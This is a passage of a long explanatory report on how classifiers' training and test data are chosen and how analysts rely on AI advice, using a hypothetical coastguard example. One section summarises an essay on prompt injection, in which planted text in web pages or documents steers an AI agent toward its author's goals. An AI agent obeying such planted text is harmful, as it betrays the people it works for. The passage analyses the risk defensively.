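People therefore see the doubtful items just above 0.5 first, then the more certain ones, and items below 0.5 only if the batch still has room. This approach reached 95% of the clusters on the same collection. On a collection of plant photographs, it barely improved on uncertainty sampling (68.4% against 67.8%).

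### Language models that need no examples

A large language model can classify documents from written instructions alone. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) describes a basic version of this for medical literature. The model receives an article's title and abstract with the criteria for inclusion, and outputs "include" or "exclude". In a second version, the researchers add a few labelled articles to the instructions, so someone has to choose those examples.

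In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a test on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry, with a definition of relevance that required legal judgement. Keeling and Mangum say in *Results Are In* that they made the document set difficult on purpose. A language model found 88% of the relevant documents, while a team of reviewers using active learning found 64%. The model was less precise, as only 29% of the documents it flagged were relevant, against 39% for the team. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the model took 18 hours of one lawyer's time and the team's review took 1,123 hours.

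Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argued that the headline result compared two different tasks. Active learning's choices counted only if a human reviewer had also marked the document relevant, while the language model's choices counted without that check. With the human check on both sides, active learning found 64% of the relevant documents and the language model 59.5%. Without it, active learning found 97% and the model 88%, but the team had to read 34,409 documents to get there. A version of active learning trained on 2,000 reviewer labels from a weighted statistical sample roughly matched the language model.

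Cormack and Grossman have spent more than a decade developing one of the competing methods, and this was a single case. Still, their correction is hard to dispute, since the human check limited only one side of the comparison. The language model's remaining advantage is that it saves reviewers' time. Active learning with 2,000 labels saves much of that time too, and it lets lawyers adjust the threshold, while the language model offered only two usable settings.

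### Which method suits which job

Labelling randomly chosen documents is good enough when the category is common. About 7% of the opioid documents were relevant, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain nearly 150 relevant ones. If only one document in 1,000 is relevant, somebody should search for examples first, as long as finding one doesn't take many times more effort than labelling one. A language model given written instructions could also produce a first list of candidates.

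After that, the choice depends on what the labels are for. A coastguard that wants to catch as many of the smugglers in its current records as possible should check the highest-ranked vessels first. If it wants a classifier for next year's traffic, and the current one already separates smugglers from honest vessels fairly well, uncertainty sampling makes better use of boardings. But uncertainty sampling is a poor choice when the classifier is weak and the examples all came from one search. In that case, the coastguard should look for smugglers unlike those it has, either with discriminative active learning, which has worked on one hard task of this kind, or by asking officers for cases the classifier scored low.

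### Labels that outlast their classifier

Labelled examples often stay in use longer than the classifier that helped choose them. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes a 2009 warning by Burr Settles, author of a standard survey, that a training set chosen with a model's help is tied to that type of model. Lowell and colleagues found the warning justified. On a collection of film reviews, one type of neural network classified 67.2% of sentences correctly after training on random examples, but 65.1% after training on examples chosen by an older type of classifier.

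Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the test with three newer language models, using examples selected with one model to train another. Of 72 such transfers, 40 beat random sampling, 15 made no clear difference and 17 did worse. When they excluded results from before the training set had 500 labels, 56 beat random sampling and 5 did worse. Selection methods that combined uncertainty with variety transferred best.

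The objection is weaker for rare categories. The film reviews were half positive and half negative, so random sampling supplied plenty of both. If smugglers are one in 1,000, a new model would have to learn from either two smugglers found by random sampling or a few hundred found with the previous model's help, and the few hundred are almost certainly more useful.

### Distorted base rates

A training set made by search usually contains far more smugglers than the strait does, so the classifier's scores come out too high. If the examples are typical of their categories, Bayes' rule gives a correction:

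real odds = odds from the score × (odds in the strait ÷ odds in the training set)

Suppose half the training vessels were smugglers and the classifier gives a new vessel a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is smuggling. In a strait where one vessel in ten smuggles, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9, so the corrected odds are 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. Where one vessel in 1,000 smuggles, the same score means a 0.4% chance.

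The correction fails if the examples aren't typical, and examples from a keyword search rarely are. If the search found only trawlers, yachts will still score too low after the correction. Silcock and Löwe point out that the statistical methods for repairing such errors require every item to have had a known, nonzero chance of being labelled. A keyword search doesn't meet this requirement because it gives most items no chance.

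Engineers can at least avoid discarding examples of honest vessels just to balance the training set. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. On the two main collections, with one to ten relevant examples, keeping many irrelevant ones produced better rankings than using a balanced set. With 50 to 150 relevant examples, the difference nearly vanished.

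### Why the test has to be random

The coastguard needs a separate random sample to measure how well the classifier works, no matter how it chooses the training examples. A test set of vessels that officers found by searching would leave out the same smugglers that the training set leaves out, so the classifier would look better than it is.

Lawyers have often tested only the discard pile, the documents that the system never sent to a reviewer. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, shows how this can mislead. In its example, reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave four million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so the estimated recall is 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the documents that reviewers did read show that only 225,000 of the 250,000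 marked relevant are relevant, and that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 of the other 750,000. The true recall is 225,000 out of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%.

The same thing happened in the Redgrave test, where a check of the discard pile put the reviewers' recall at 100% and a random sample of all the documents put it at 64%. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and colleagues, 2024) had already compared two review tools in Irish litigation. ACEDS reports that the discard-pile method overstated recall there by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In April 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing lawsuits over insulin prices ordered one defendant to sample the full set of documents instead.

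Random testing needs a large sample when the category is rare. Redgrave's sample of 1,000 documents contained 73 relevant ones, which put the reviewers' recall between 52% and 75%. In a strait where one vessel in 1,000 smuggles, a sample of that size would contain about one smuggler. The coastguard can make fewer boardings by sampling flagged vessels more heavily, as long as it records each vessel's chance of selection. Cormack and Grossman's 2014 study estimated recall this way, weighting each relevant document in the sample by one divided by its chance of selection. If the coastguard boards one flagged vessel in ten and one unflagged vessel in 1,000, each smuggler it finds counts as ten in the first group and 1,000 in the second. The estimate is right on average, but finding a single smuggler among the unflagged vessels can change it greatly.

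The test also depends on the person who supplies the answers. After Redgrave showed its expert the language model's reasoning on documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed ten of them to relevant. Nobody ran the same check on the 73 he had marked relevant.

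## Who should choose what is collected once the system is running?

Once officers act on a classifier's flags, the classifier influences its own future data. The coastguard sends boats to flagged vessels, inspectors record what they find, and engineers retrain the classifier on those records. The records leave out any vessel that nobody boards, whatever it carries.

### Outcomes that nobody records

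Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Data have selective labels when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if a judge released that defendant, so the records hold no outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail.

Suppose the coastguard boards only the 170 flagged vessels out of 1,000. It will catch 80 smugglers and miss the 20 that the classifier did not flag. The classifier's hit rate is therefore 80%, but it looks like 100% in the coastguard's records, which include only the smugglers caught. If engineers then treat every unboarded vessel as honest, they will train the next classifier to miss the same 20.

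The gap affects some comparisons more than others. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that D'Amour advised as a graduate student, which wanted to compare software with the officers who approved its small loans. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right, but when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. If the second case occurred with 100 applicants out of 1,000, the software might have made anything from 100 fewer mistakes than the officers to 100 more.

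A randomised trial can recover part of what is missing, using a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour describes. On the strait, the coastguard would randomly divide 2,000 vessels into two equal groups. Officers who see the classifier's flags would choose 170 vessels to board in one group, and officers without the flags would choose 170 in the other. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same number of smugglers, and nobody has to know that number. If the first team finds 80 smugglers and the second finds 50, the second team missed about 30 more than the first. For a classifier that would choose boardings without an officer, the same trial gives only a range.

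De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision makers knew. One reason, which also applied to keyword searches, is that some kinds of case never had a chance of entering the records.

### How patrols get stuck

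Selective labels become more harmful when the records also decide where to look next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this in software that sends police patrols to areas according to past crime data. Their simplest model has one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each area. Each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day runs as follows:

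1. The program draws a ball, and its colour decides which area the officer visits. The ball goes back into the urn.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's real crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random value. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. With 11 balls for the first area and 10 for the second, the first area's final share is between about 32% and 73% in 19 runs out of 20.

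If the rates differ, the chance that the next new ball belongs to area A is

P(new ball is A's) = n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n is the number of balls an area has and λ is its crime rate. Take rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, with equal numbers of balls. Area B then receives 52.4% of the new balls, so its share rises and it gets more visits. When its share has reached 90%, it receives 90.8% of the new balls. The new balls always favour B more than the existing ones do, and in the end all the patrols go there.

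Whether that result is a problem depends on what the patrols are for. Ensign and colleagues want each area to receive patrols in proportion to its crime, which would mean 52.4% for B. A coastguard that wanted as many finds as possible would be right to send every boat to B, the 11% area, as long as its visits didn't scare the smugglers away. Concentrating patrols there does harm when the rates change and nobody is left in A to notice, or when people read the records as a measure of crime.

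The slide can also take a very long time. With rates this close and equal records at the start, the total number of records would have to grow billions of times over before B's share reached 90%, if growth followed its average course. The slide is faster when the rates differ more or when old records are discarded. Ensign and colleagues ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day, since real policing software also discounts old records. In their main comparison, the busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days the model was sending all of them there.

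Residents' crime reports are a partial remedy, because people can phone the police from an area with no patrols. When reports count as much as officers' own finds, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of the patrols, which is fairly close to the correct share. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Smuggling also has few victims who would call the coastguard.

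Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the data going into the program. After each find, the program draws a second ball and keeps the record only if that ball has the other area's colour. If 90% of patrols go to A, it discards 90% of the finds from A and 10% of those from B. With the same crime rate λ in both, the records then grow at the same pace:

- Area A: 0.9 × λ × 0.1 = 0.09λ
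- Area B: 0.1 × λ × 0.9 = 0.09λ

When the rates differ, the records grow in proportion to them, but the program discards 82% of the finds in this example. Dividing each find by its area's chance of a visit has the same effect without discarding any. Cormack and Grossman used that kind of weighting to estimate recall in legal review.

The correction also helped PredPol, a commercial program that predicts crime the way seismologists predict aftershocks. Without the correction, its predictions over 300 simulated years varied wildly from run to run and did not settle on the right split. With it, they stayed around the right split but remained noisy. All these tests were simulations in which officers found crime at its true rate, so they show how patrols can get stuck, but not how often this has happened to a real police force.

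### Two areas with equal catches

Neither version of the correction works for an area that gets no visits. In the urn model, both areas always have some chance of a visit, but a commander may send everyone to the top of the list.

Suppose the coastguard makes ten visits a day and two stretches of water each yield 0.1 finds per visit. The south has 11 finds on record and the north has 10, so all ten visits go to the south. The table compares this with a rule that reserves one visit a day for the north.

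| After 100 days | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| All visits follow the record: visits made | 1,000 | 0 |
| All visits follow the record: finds on record | 111 | 10 |
| One visit a day reserved: visits made | 900 | 100 |
| One visit a day reserved: finds on record | 101 | 20 |
| One visit a day reserved: new finds per visit | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the first rule, the south seems to have eleven times as much smuggling, and each day's finds strengthen that impression. Under the second rule, the totals are still uneven, at 101 to 20. Only the rate of finds per visit shows that the two areas are equal, and the coastguard can calculate that rate only if it also records the visits where it found nothing.

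The reserved visit doesn't reduce the number of finds here because the areas are equal. If the north had no smugglers, the reserved visits would mean ten fewer finds over 100 days. If the north yielded 0.2 finds per visit, sending everyone south would miss 100 finds over the same period. The reserved visits would bring in about 20 finds instead of the expected ten, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

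The coastguard would need more than 4,000 visits to the north to detect a small difference in rates, such as 11% rather than 10%. That would take over eleven years at one visit a day. It can accept this uncertainty because it loses at most one find every ten days as a result.

### When analysts choose the evidence

People can also get stuck through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief or to give such evidence too much weight. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) traces the idea to a 1960 experiment by Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspected "numbers that go up by two" would typically try 1-3-5 and hear that it fitted. The real rule was any three ascending numbers. Trying 1-2-10 would have exposed the mistake,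 but people seldom tried a sequence that their own rule excluded.

Klayman and Ha objected in 1987 that checking expected cases is sometimes the only way to prove oneself wrong. An analyst who suspects southern trawlers and has them boarded will find out if most are honest. But these boardings expose false alarms and not missed smugglers, so the analyst's records have the same gap as the classifier's.

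In a 1989 experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, which Cheikes and colleagues set out to replicate, pairs of Army intelligence analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would use to attack. They then received three rounds of 15 reports. Each round had three reports supporting each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral ones, so the evidence favoured neither of the two. The analysts' confidence in their first choice tended to rise anyway. They looked for confirming reports and gave them more weight, and they sometimes interpreted contrary reports as enemy deception.

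Cheikes and colleagues asked 24 employees of a research corporation, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, to explain the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the gunpowder in too hard, a spark from static electricity, and sabotage. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each round. They also rated each item from −2 to +2 for each explanation. Half of them entered these ratings as they read, in a grid that sets every item against every explanation. This method, called analysis of competing hypotheses, is supposed to reduce confirmation bias. The others filled in the grid at the end.

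The more points a participant had given an explanation, the more favourably they tended to rate the next round's evidence for it. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Participants rarely reversed the direction of the evidence (only 14 of 984 ratings had the opposite sign to the researchers' own), but they were biased in how much weight they gave it. Among participants without analytical experience, the correlation was 0.19 with the grid and 0.77 without it. Among experienced analysts, for whom the method was designed, the figures were 0.30 and 0.18, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so the method had no detectable benefit for them.

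The correlation has a second possible explanation. The experiment did not assign participants' first beliefs at random, so an engineer who finds mechanical causes convincing could rate them highly early and late without the early belief affecting the later ratings. Everyone also received the same 60 items, so the experiment measured how people weigh evidence but could not measure which evidence they would have looked for.

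A simpler aid worked better in Lehner, Adelman and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias in the Analysis of Remote Sensing Data*. Ten specialists in identifying materials from the light they reflect each assessed six suggested findings, such as a chemical leak, three of which were false. Five worked unaided and accepted false findings in 7 of 15 cases. The other five had to list alternative causes for each sign, such as a sensor error or an earlier spill, and accepted false findings in 2 of 15. Both groups did well on the true findings (12 and 13 out of 15). Each problem took about 31 minutes with the lists and 19 without.

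A colleague suggested to Lehner et al. that the unaided specialists were just being careful, because missing a leak is worse than a false alarm. That may explain some of the errors, but not why listing alternatives removed most of them. The study had only ten participants, so the result needs repeating. The specialists also worked with data that somebody else had chosen, so there is less evidence on how analysts choose what to collect than on how they interpret what they are given.

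### What each one misses

A program that ranks areas by past finds has no information about a harbour that opened last week. It may also treat a gap in the radar record as empty water when the radar was out of order. An officer can learn both from a phone call. But officers can get bored with quiet water, and they are less likely to notice that no boat has visited the north channel for sixty days, which a program can work out by counting.

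These strengths complement each other only if the officer and the classifier draw on different information. If the officer's experience and the classifier's training come from the same boardings of trawlers, both will miss yachts, and their agreement adds little information.

The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) sketches a division of labour for intelligence agencies. Analysts would enter their questions and rate their importance. The system would find relevant material, point out information that fits no existing model, and search for evidence both for and against the leading hypotheses. The analysts in the 1989 experiment failed to search for contrary evidence. But the system would learn what to recommend from the analysts' ratings of earlier material, so an analyst who rated southern reports as useful would get more of them. The sketch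 was a research agenda, and it doesn't address this feedback loop.

### Observations that an opponent controls

So far the strait's data have been incomplete, but nobody has deliberately distorted them. Smugglers have reason to mislead the coastguard, and a system that sends patrols where past finds were made magnifies the effect of a deception. If smugglers send a decoy vessel south, its capture counts as a real find, and the system sends more patrols there. A false tip can also lead an officer to send patrols to the wrong area.

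*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier published on Schneier on Security, extends the worry to AI agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly uses tools to reach a goal. An agent observes web pages, documents and the output of other programs, any of which an outsider may have written. The model receives both its instructions and its data as text and can't reliably tell them apart, so outside text can work as a command, a problem known as prompt injection. Raghavan and Schneier think this may be impossible to fix in current language models. Better accuracy wouldn't help, because an agent that reads a planted document correctly still does what the document's author wanted.

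They also argue that a faster loop makes matters worse because it leaves "less time for verification." In their view, designers can have any two of speed, intelligence and security, but not all three, because a fast and capable agent can't check its inputs, and checking everything would make it slow.

The essay is less convincing on history. Boyd built much of his theory on confusing an adversary, and the essay itself mentions stealth and jamming as successful ways to fool radar, which undercuts its claim that traditional OODA analysis assumed trustworthy inputs. The change is that more outsiders can now supply an observation, because anyone can publish a web page, while faking a radar echo takes equipment and some knowledge of physics.

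Raghavan and Schneier conclude that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. A reader replied below the essay that hospitals and shops depend on fallible people and mostly work. The coastguard on the strait can likewise work with fallible sources by requiring two independent ones before it sends a boat. Broadcast positions, radar and a camera can each be fooled, but fooling all three at once is harder. Ten websites that copied one report would count as a single source.

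### Dividing the choice

People are best placed to choose the question, such as which channel smugglers are using this month, and to decide how much worse a missed smuggler is than a wasted boarding. The program can then rank vessels and areas by how likely another look is to change the answer. Officers need to be able to add to the list when they have information that the program lacks.

The program should choose a fixed share of the visits at random from all the traffic, including vessels with low scores and waters with no recorded finds. If officers picked these vessels themselves, their habits would again influence which data is collected. Smugglers also can't predict a random draw.

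On any given day, the random boardings will look like a waste. With the costs used earlier, boarding an unflagged vessel costs 20 and prevents an average loss of 2.4. A hundred such boardings would find two or three smugglers on average, with a 9% chance of finding none. They are worthwhile only when they change later decisions, for instance by revealing that a quarter of the yachts carry contraband. So the coastguard should fix the share of random boardings in advance, before a busy commander has a reason to cut it.

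Each record should include its source and date. If an informant turns out to be lying, analysts can use the source to withdraw everything that informant supplied. The date is needed because a true record can become outdated, as the target record at Minab in Iran did (see the wartime cases). Neither the source nor the date proves that a record is true. The coastguard should also note whether a flag, an officer's hunch, a tip or random selection led to each visit, since only the random visits give a fair estimate of smuggling in the strait as a whole.

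None of the studies above tested this arrangement as a whole. The case for the random share is the strongest part because its arithmetic holds for any classifier. The right size for the share is harder to settle, and depends on how large a difference the coastguard needs to detect and how soon.

### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act puts part of this responsibility on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, *Article 26* requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

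The article doesn't say how a deployer should check that data are representative. A coastguard that boarded only flagged vessels would struggle to show that its data were, whereas random boardings of unflagged vessels would give it figures to use as evidence. Six months of logs would not be enough, because one such boarding a day would find only about four smugglers in that time.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some policing and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes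 significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a navy that ran the strait's classifier for defence alone would not have these duties.

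## What does it mean to trust a classifier the right amount?

However well the coastguard chooses its data, an analyst still has to decide what to do about each flag. People often describe the aim as trusting the classifier the right amount, but that conflates three things: the analyst's opinion of the classifier, what the analyst does with its flags, and how good the flags are.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

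Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as boarding the flagged vessel, checking it with a camera first, or ignoring the flag. Trustworthiness is what the machine can actually do in the situation at hand.

Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An analyst who trusts the classifier may still ignore a flag because no boat is free. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the opposite case, in which a customer distrusts a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system agreed with its recommendations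 more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in agreement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

Lee and See use three measures for how well trust matches trustworthiness:

- *Calibration* is whether the level of trust fits what the machine can do. An analyst who hears that the classifier catches 80% of smugglers may conclude that 80% of its flags are right. Only 47% are, so the analyst trusts it too much.
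- *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A flag with a score of 0.95 should be right more often than one with a score of 0.61. An analyst who treats them alike has poor resolution, even if their trust is about right on average.
- *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An analyst might trust flags on trawlers but not on yachts, which the classifier has rarely seen, and might trust all flags less while heavy rain clutters the radar.

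Calibration here refers to the analyst's trust in the classifier, while calibrated confidence refers to the classifier's scores. An analyst can badly misjudge a classifier even when its scores are perfectly calibrated.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene as the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

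Parasuraman and Riley trace a lot of disuse to false alarms. Designers often cause these by forgetting the base rate when they balance false alarms against misses, so an operator who stops responding may not be at fault. But it can still be worth responding to a flag that is usually wrong, so telling disuse from good sense requires a rule for when to act.

### When to act on a flag

Ignoring a flag costs *p* × M on average, where *p* is the probability that the flag is right and M is the cost of a miss. If acting costs C whatever the vessel carries, the analyst should act when

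*p* > C ÷ M

With the costs used earlier, this gives the familiar threshold of 20%, which a flag that is right 47% of the time clears comfortably.

If smuggling falls to 1% of vessels, only about 7% of flags are correct, which is no longer enough to justify an inspection, even though the classifier has not changed. Out of 1,000 vessels, following the flags would mean 107 inspections and two missed smugglers, at a total cost of 2,340, whereas letting every vessel through would cost 1,000. An analyst who ignored the flags in that strait would be right to do so, though it would look like disuse.

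With the 20% threshold, this classifier's flags are worth following when between about 3% and 53% of vessels are smuggling. Below that range the analyst should ignore the flags, and above it the analyst should inspect the unflagged vessels too. The right amount of trust in a classifier therefore also depends on the base rate and the costs, which its specification doesn't include.

The simple rule assumes that an inspection costs the same whatever the inspectors find. If boarding an honest vessel also brings 40 in complaints and compensation, the analyst has to compare two amounts: F, the cost of boarding an honest vessel, and B, the net saving from boarding a smuggler. The rule becomes

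*p* > F ÷ (F + B) = 60 ÷ (60 + 80) ≈ 43%

A flag that is right 47% of the time now only just passes.

The rule also affects how a commander should judge analysts afterwards. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the machine could be expected to do better than the person. In its example, a machine gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart. On the strait, outcome grading would count 90 of the 170 boardings as over-reliance, even though every one of them followed the best available policy. Fok and Weld prefer strategy grading,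 which is the fairer test for a commander reviewing a month of boardings, although it requires somebody to know the probabilities.

### What a good team could gain

Suppose an analyst classifies 80% of vessels correctly and a machine 85%. If someone always picked the right answer whenever the two disagreed, the team would fail only when both were wrong. With independent errors, meaning that a vessel that fools the machine is no more likely than any other to fool the analyst, the team's accuracy would be

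1 − (0.20 × 0.15) = 97%

If the analyst also misclassifies every vessel the machine gets wrong, both are wrong on 15% of vessels. Together they can be right on at most 85%, which the machine achieves alone, so the analyst adds nothing, however wisely they use the machine.

Even with independent errors, 97% accuracy is hard to reach. The analyst and the machine disagree on 29% of vessels, and the machine is right in 17 of every 29 disagreements. An analyst who makes the final decision has to pick the correct answer in more than 59% of these disagreements to beat the machine alone. Picking correctly only half the time lowers the team's accuracy to 82.5%.

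How easily a person can check the machine's answers may matter more than how often the machine is right. Fok and Weld describe a machine that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose answers people can verify perfectly. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, because they would accept the 10% of answers that are right and solve the rest themselves (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). On the strait, a person checks the answer by opening the hold, which costs 20 each time.

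### How researchers score reliance

The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the machine's. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider a machine that is right in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it in seven. The agreement rate is 70% whether the person overrides the machine's three errors and gets all ten decisions right, or overrides three of its correct decisions and gets only four right.

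Agreement also includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without help. The switch rate excludes these cases because it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the machine's answer, but it doesn't separate good switches from bad ones.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer, see the advice, and answer again. They score two kinds of disagreement separately:

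- *Relative AI reliance*: when the person was wrong and the machine right, how often did the person switch?
- *Relative self-reliance*: when the person was right and the machine wrong, how often did the person hold firm?

The table applies these scores to two imaginary analysts who each judge 1,000 vessels. Both start at 80% accuracy and work with the 85% accurate machine, whose errors are independent of theirs. They reconsider only when the machine's answer differs from their own.

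| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the machine is right (170 cases) | 130 | 85 |
| Switches when the machine is wrong (120 cases) | 15 | 60 |
| Agreement rate | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 76% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 88% | 50% |
| Final accuracy | 91.5% | 82.5% |

The agreement and switch rates are identical, but A beats the machine while B might as well toss a coin over each disagreement.

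Combining the two kinds of case into one score can hide a problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people follow the advice more, but there was no sign that people could tell good advice from bad.

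Asking for a first answer also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people in many real jobs see the case and the advice together, and that committing to an answer may make them cling to it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids these problems in experiments that recorded no first answer by estimating it from a control group that worked without AI. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, so the scores may not apply to people working on a watch floor.

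All of these scores treat errors alike. Following wrong advice that nobody could have recognised counts the same as ignoring an obvious warning. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal chooser who has the same information and picks whichever answer has the better expected payoff. They calculate four results:

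- *Baseline*: the better of always following the person and always following the machine.
- *Benchmark*: what the ideal chooser achieves.
- *Constrained benchmark*: what the ideal chooser achieves if it must side with the machine in the same share of disagreements as the real person did.
- *Actual performance*: what the real person achieves with the machine's help.

They then split the person's shortfall in two:

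reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual performance) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the information on the screen would let an ideal chooser settle every disagreement correctly. The baseline is then 85% and the benchmark 97%. The ideal chooser sides with the machine in 59% of disagreements. If it could do so in only 50%, as both analysts did, it would reach 94.5%. Both analysts therefore have a reliance loss of 2.5 points, or 21% of the 12-point gap between baseline and benchmark. A's discrimination loss is 3 points (25%) and B's is 12 points (100%). Telling B to trust the machine more would recover very little, because B needs help seeing which flags are wrong.

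Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the machine somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

The benchmark is the weak point of the method because researchers have to estimate it. When nearly every case is unique, an ideal chooser fitted to the results performs as if it had seen the answers. The benchmark is then too high, and people's discrimination looks worse than it is. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower estimate of the benchmark, and their conclusions held.

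### Counting the same evidence twice

An analyst notices that a vessel has stopped broadcasting its position. Suppose such gaps are twice as common among smuggling vessels as among honest ones. The odds of smuggling rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%, which is just under the threshold for boarding. Then a program that has reacted only to the gap issues an alert for the same vessel. If the analyst treats the alert as fresh evidence and doubles the odds again, the estimate rises to 31% and a boat goes out, even though the alert added no new information. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

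Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of it. They measure evidence in log odds, so that adding evidence is the same as multiplying odds. A person who ignores the overlap combines the two sources like this:

combined evidence = own evidence + β × machine's evidence

Here β is the person's trust, and 1 means full weight. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. A fully rational person would reduce the weights to allow for λ, but this person doesn't.

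In the model, the machine makes such a person less accurate than they would be alone if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the strength of the machine's evidence, relative to the person's own, is below

(β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β

With full trust and 90% overlap, that limit is 0.8, so a machine does harm if its evidence is less than 80% as strong as the person's. If the person gives the machine only half weight, the limit drops to 0.6. Distrust therefore protects people from a weak machine that repeats what they already know. When the machine is strong, however, distrust wastes good evidence, and the machine alone overtakes the team sooner. Setting β to 1 does not always make the team most accurate.

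The harm is modest unless people also trust the machine too much. Take the case of an analyst who is right 80% of the time alone and a classifier that is right 67% of the time and shares 90% of its evidence with the analyst. By the model's formulas, the analyst's accuracy falls to about 79% with the classifier, which is the worst case for this overlap at full trust. If the analyst gives the classifier double weight, accuracy drops to 77%.

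Kong and colleagues fitted the model to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but people gave the machine's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone scored 88%, while people using it scored 85%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so the experiment hardly tests what happens when overlap is high. The data also ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely.

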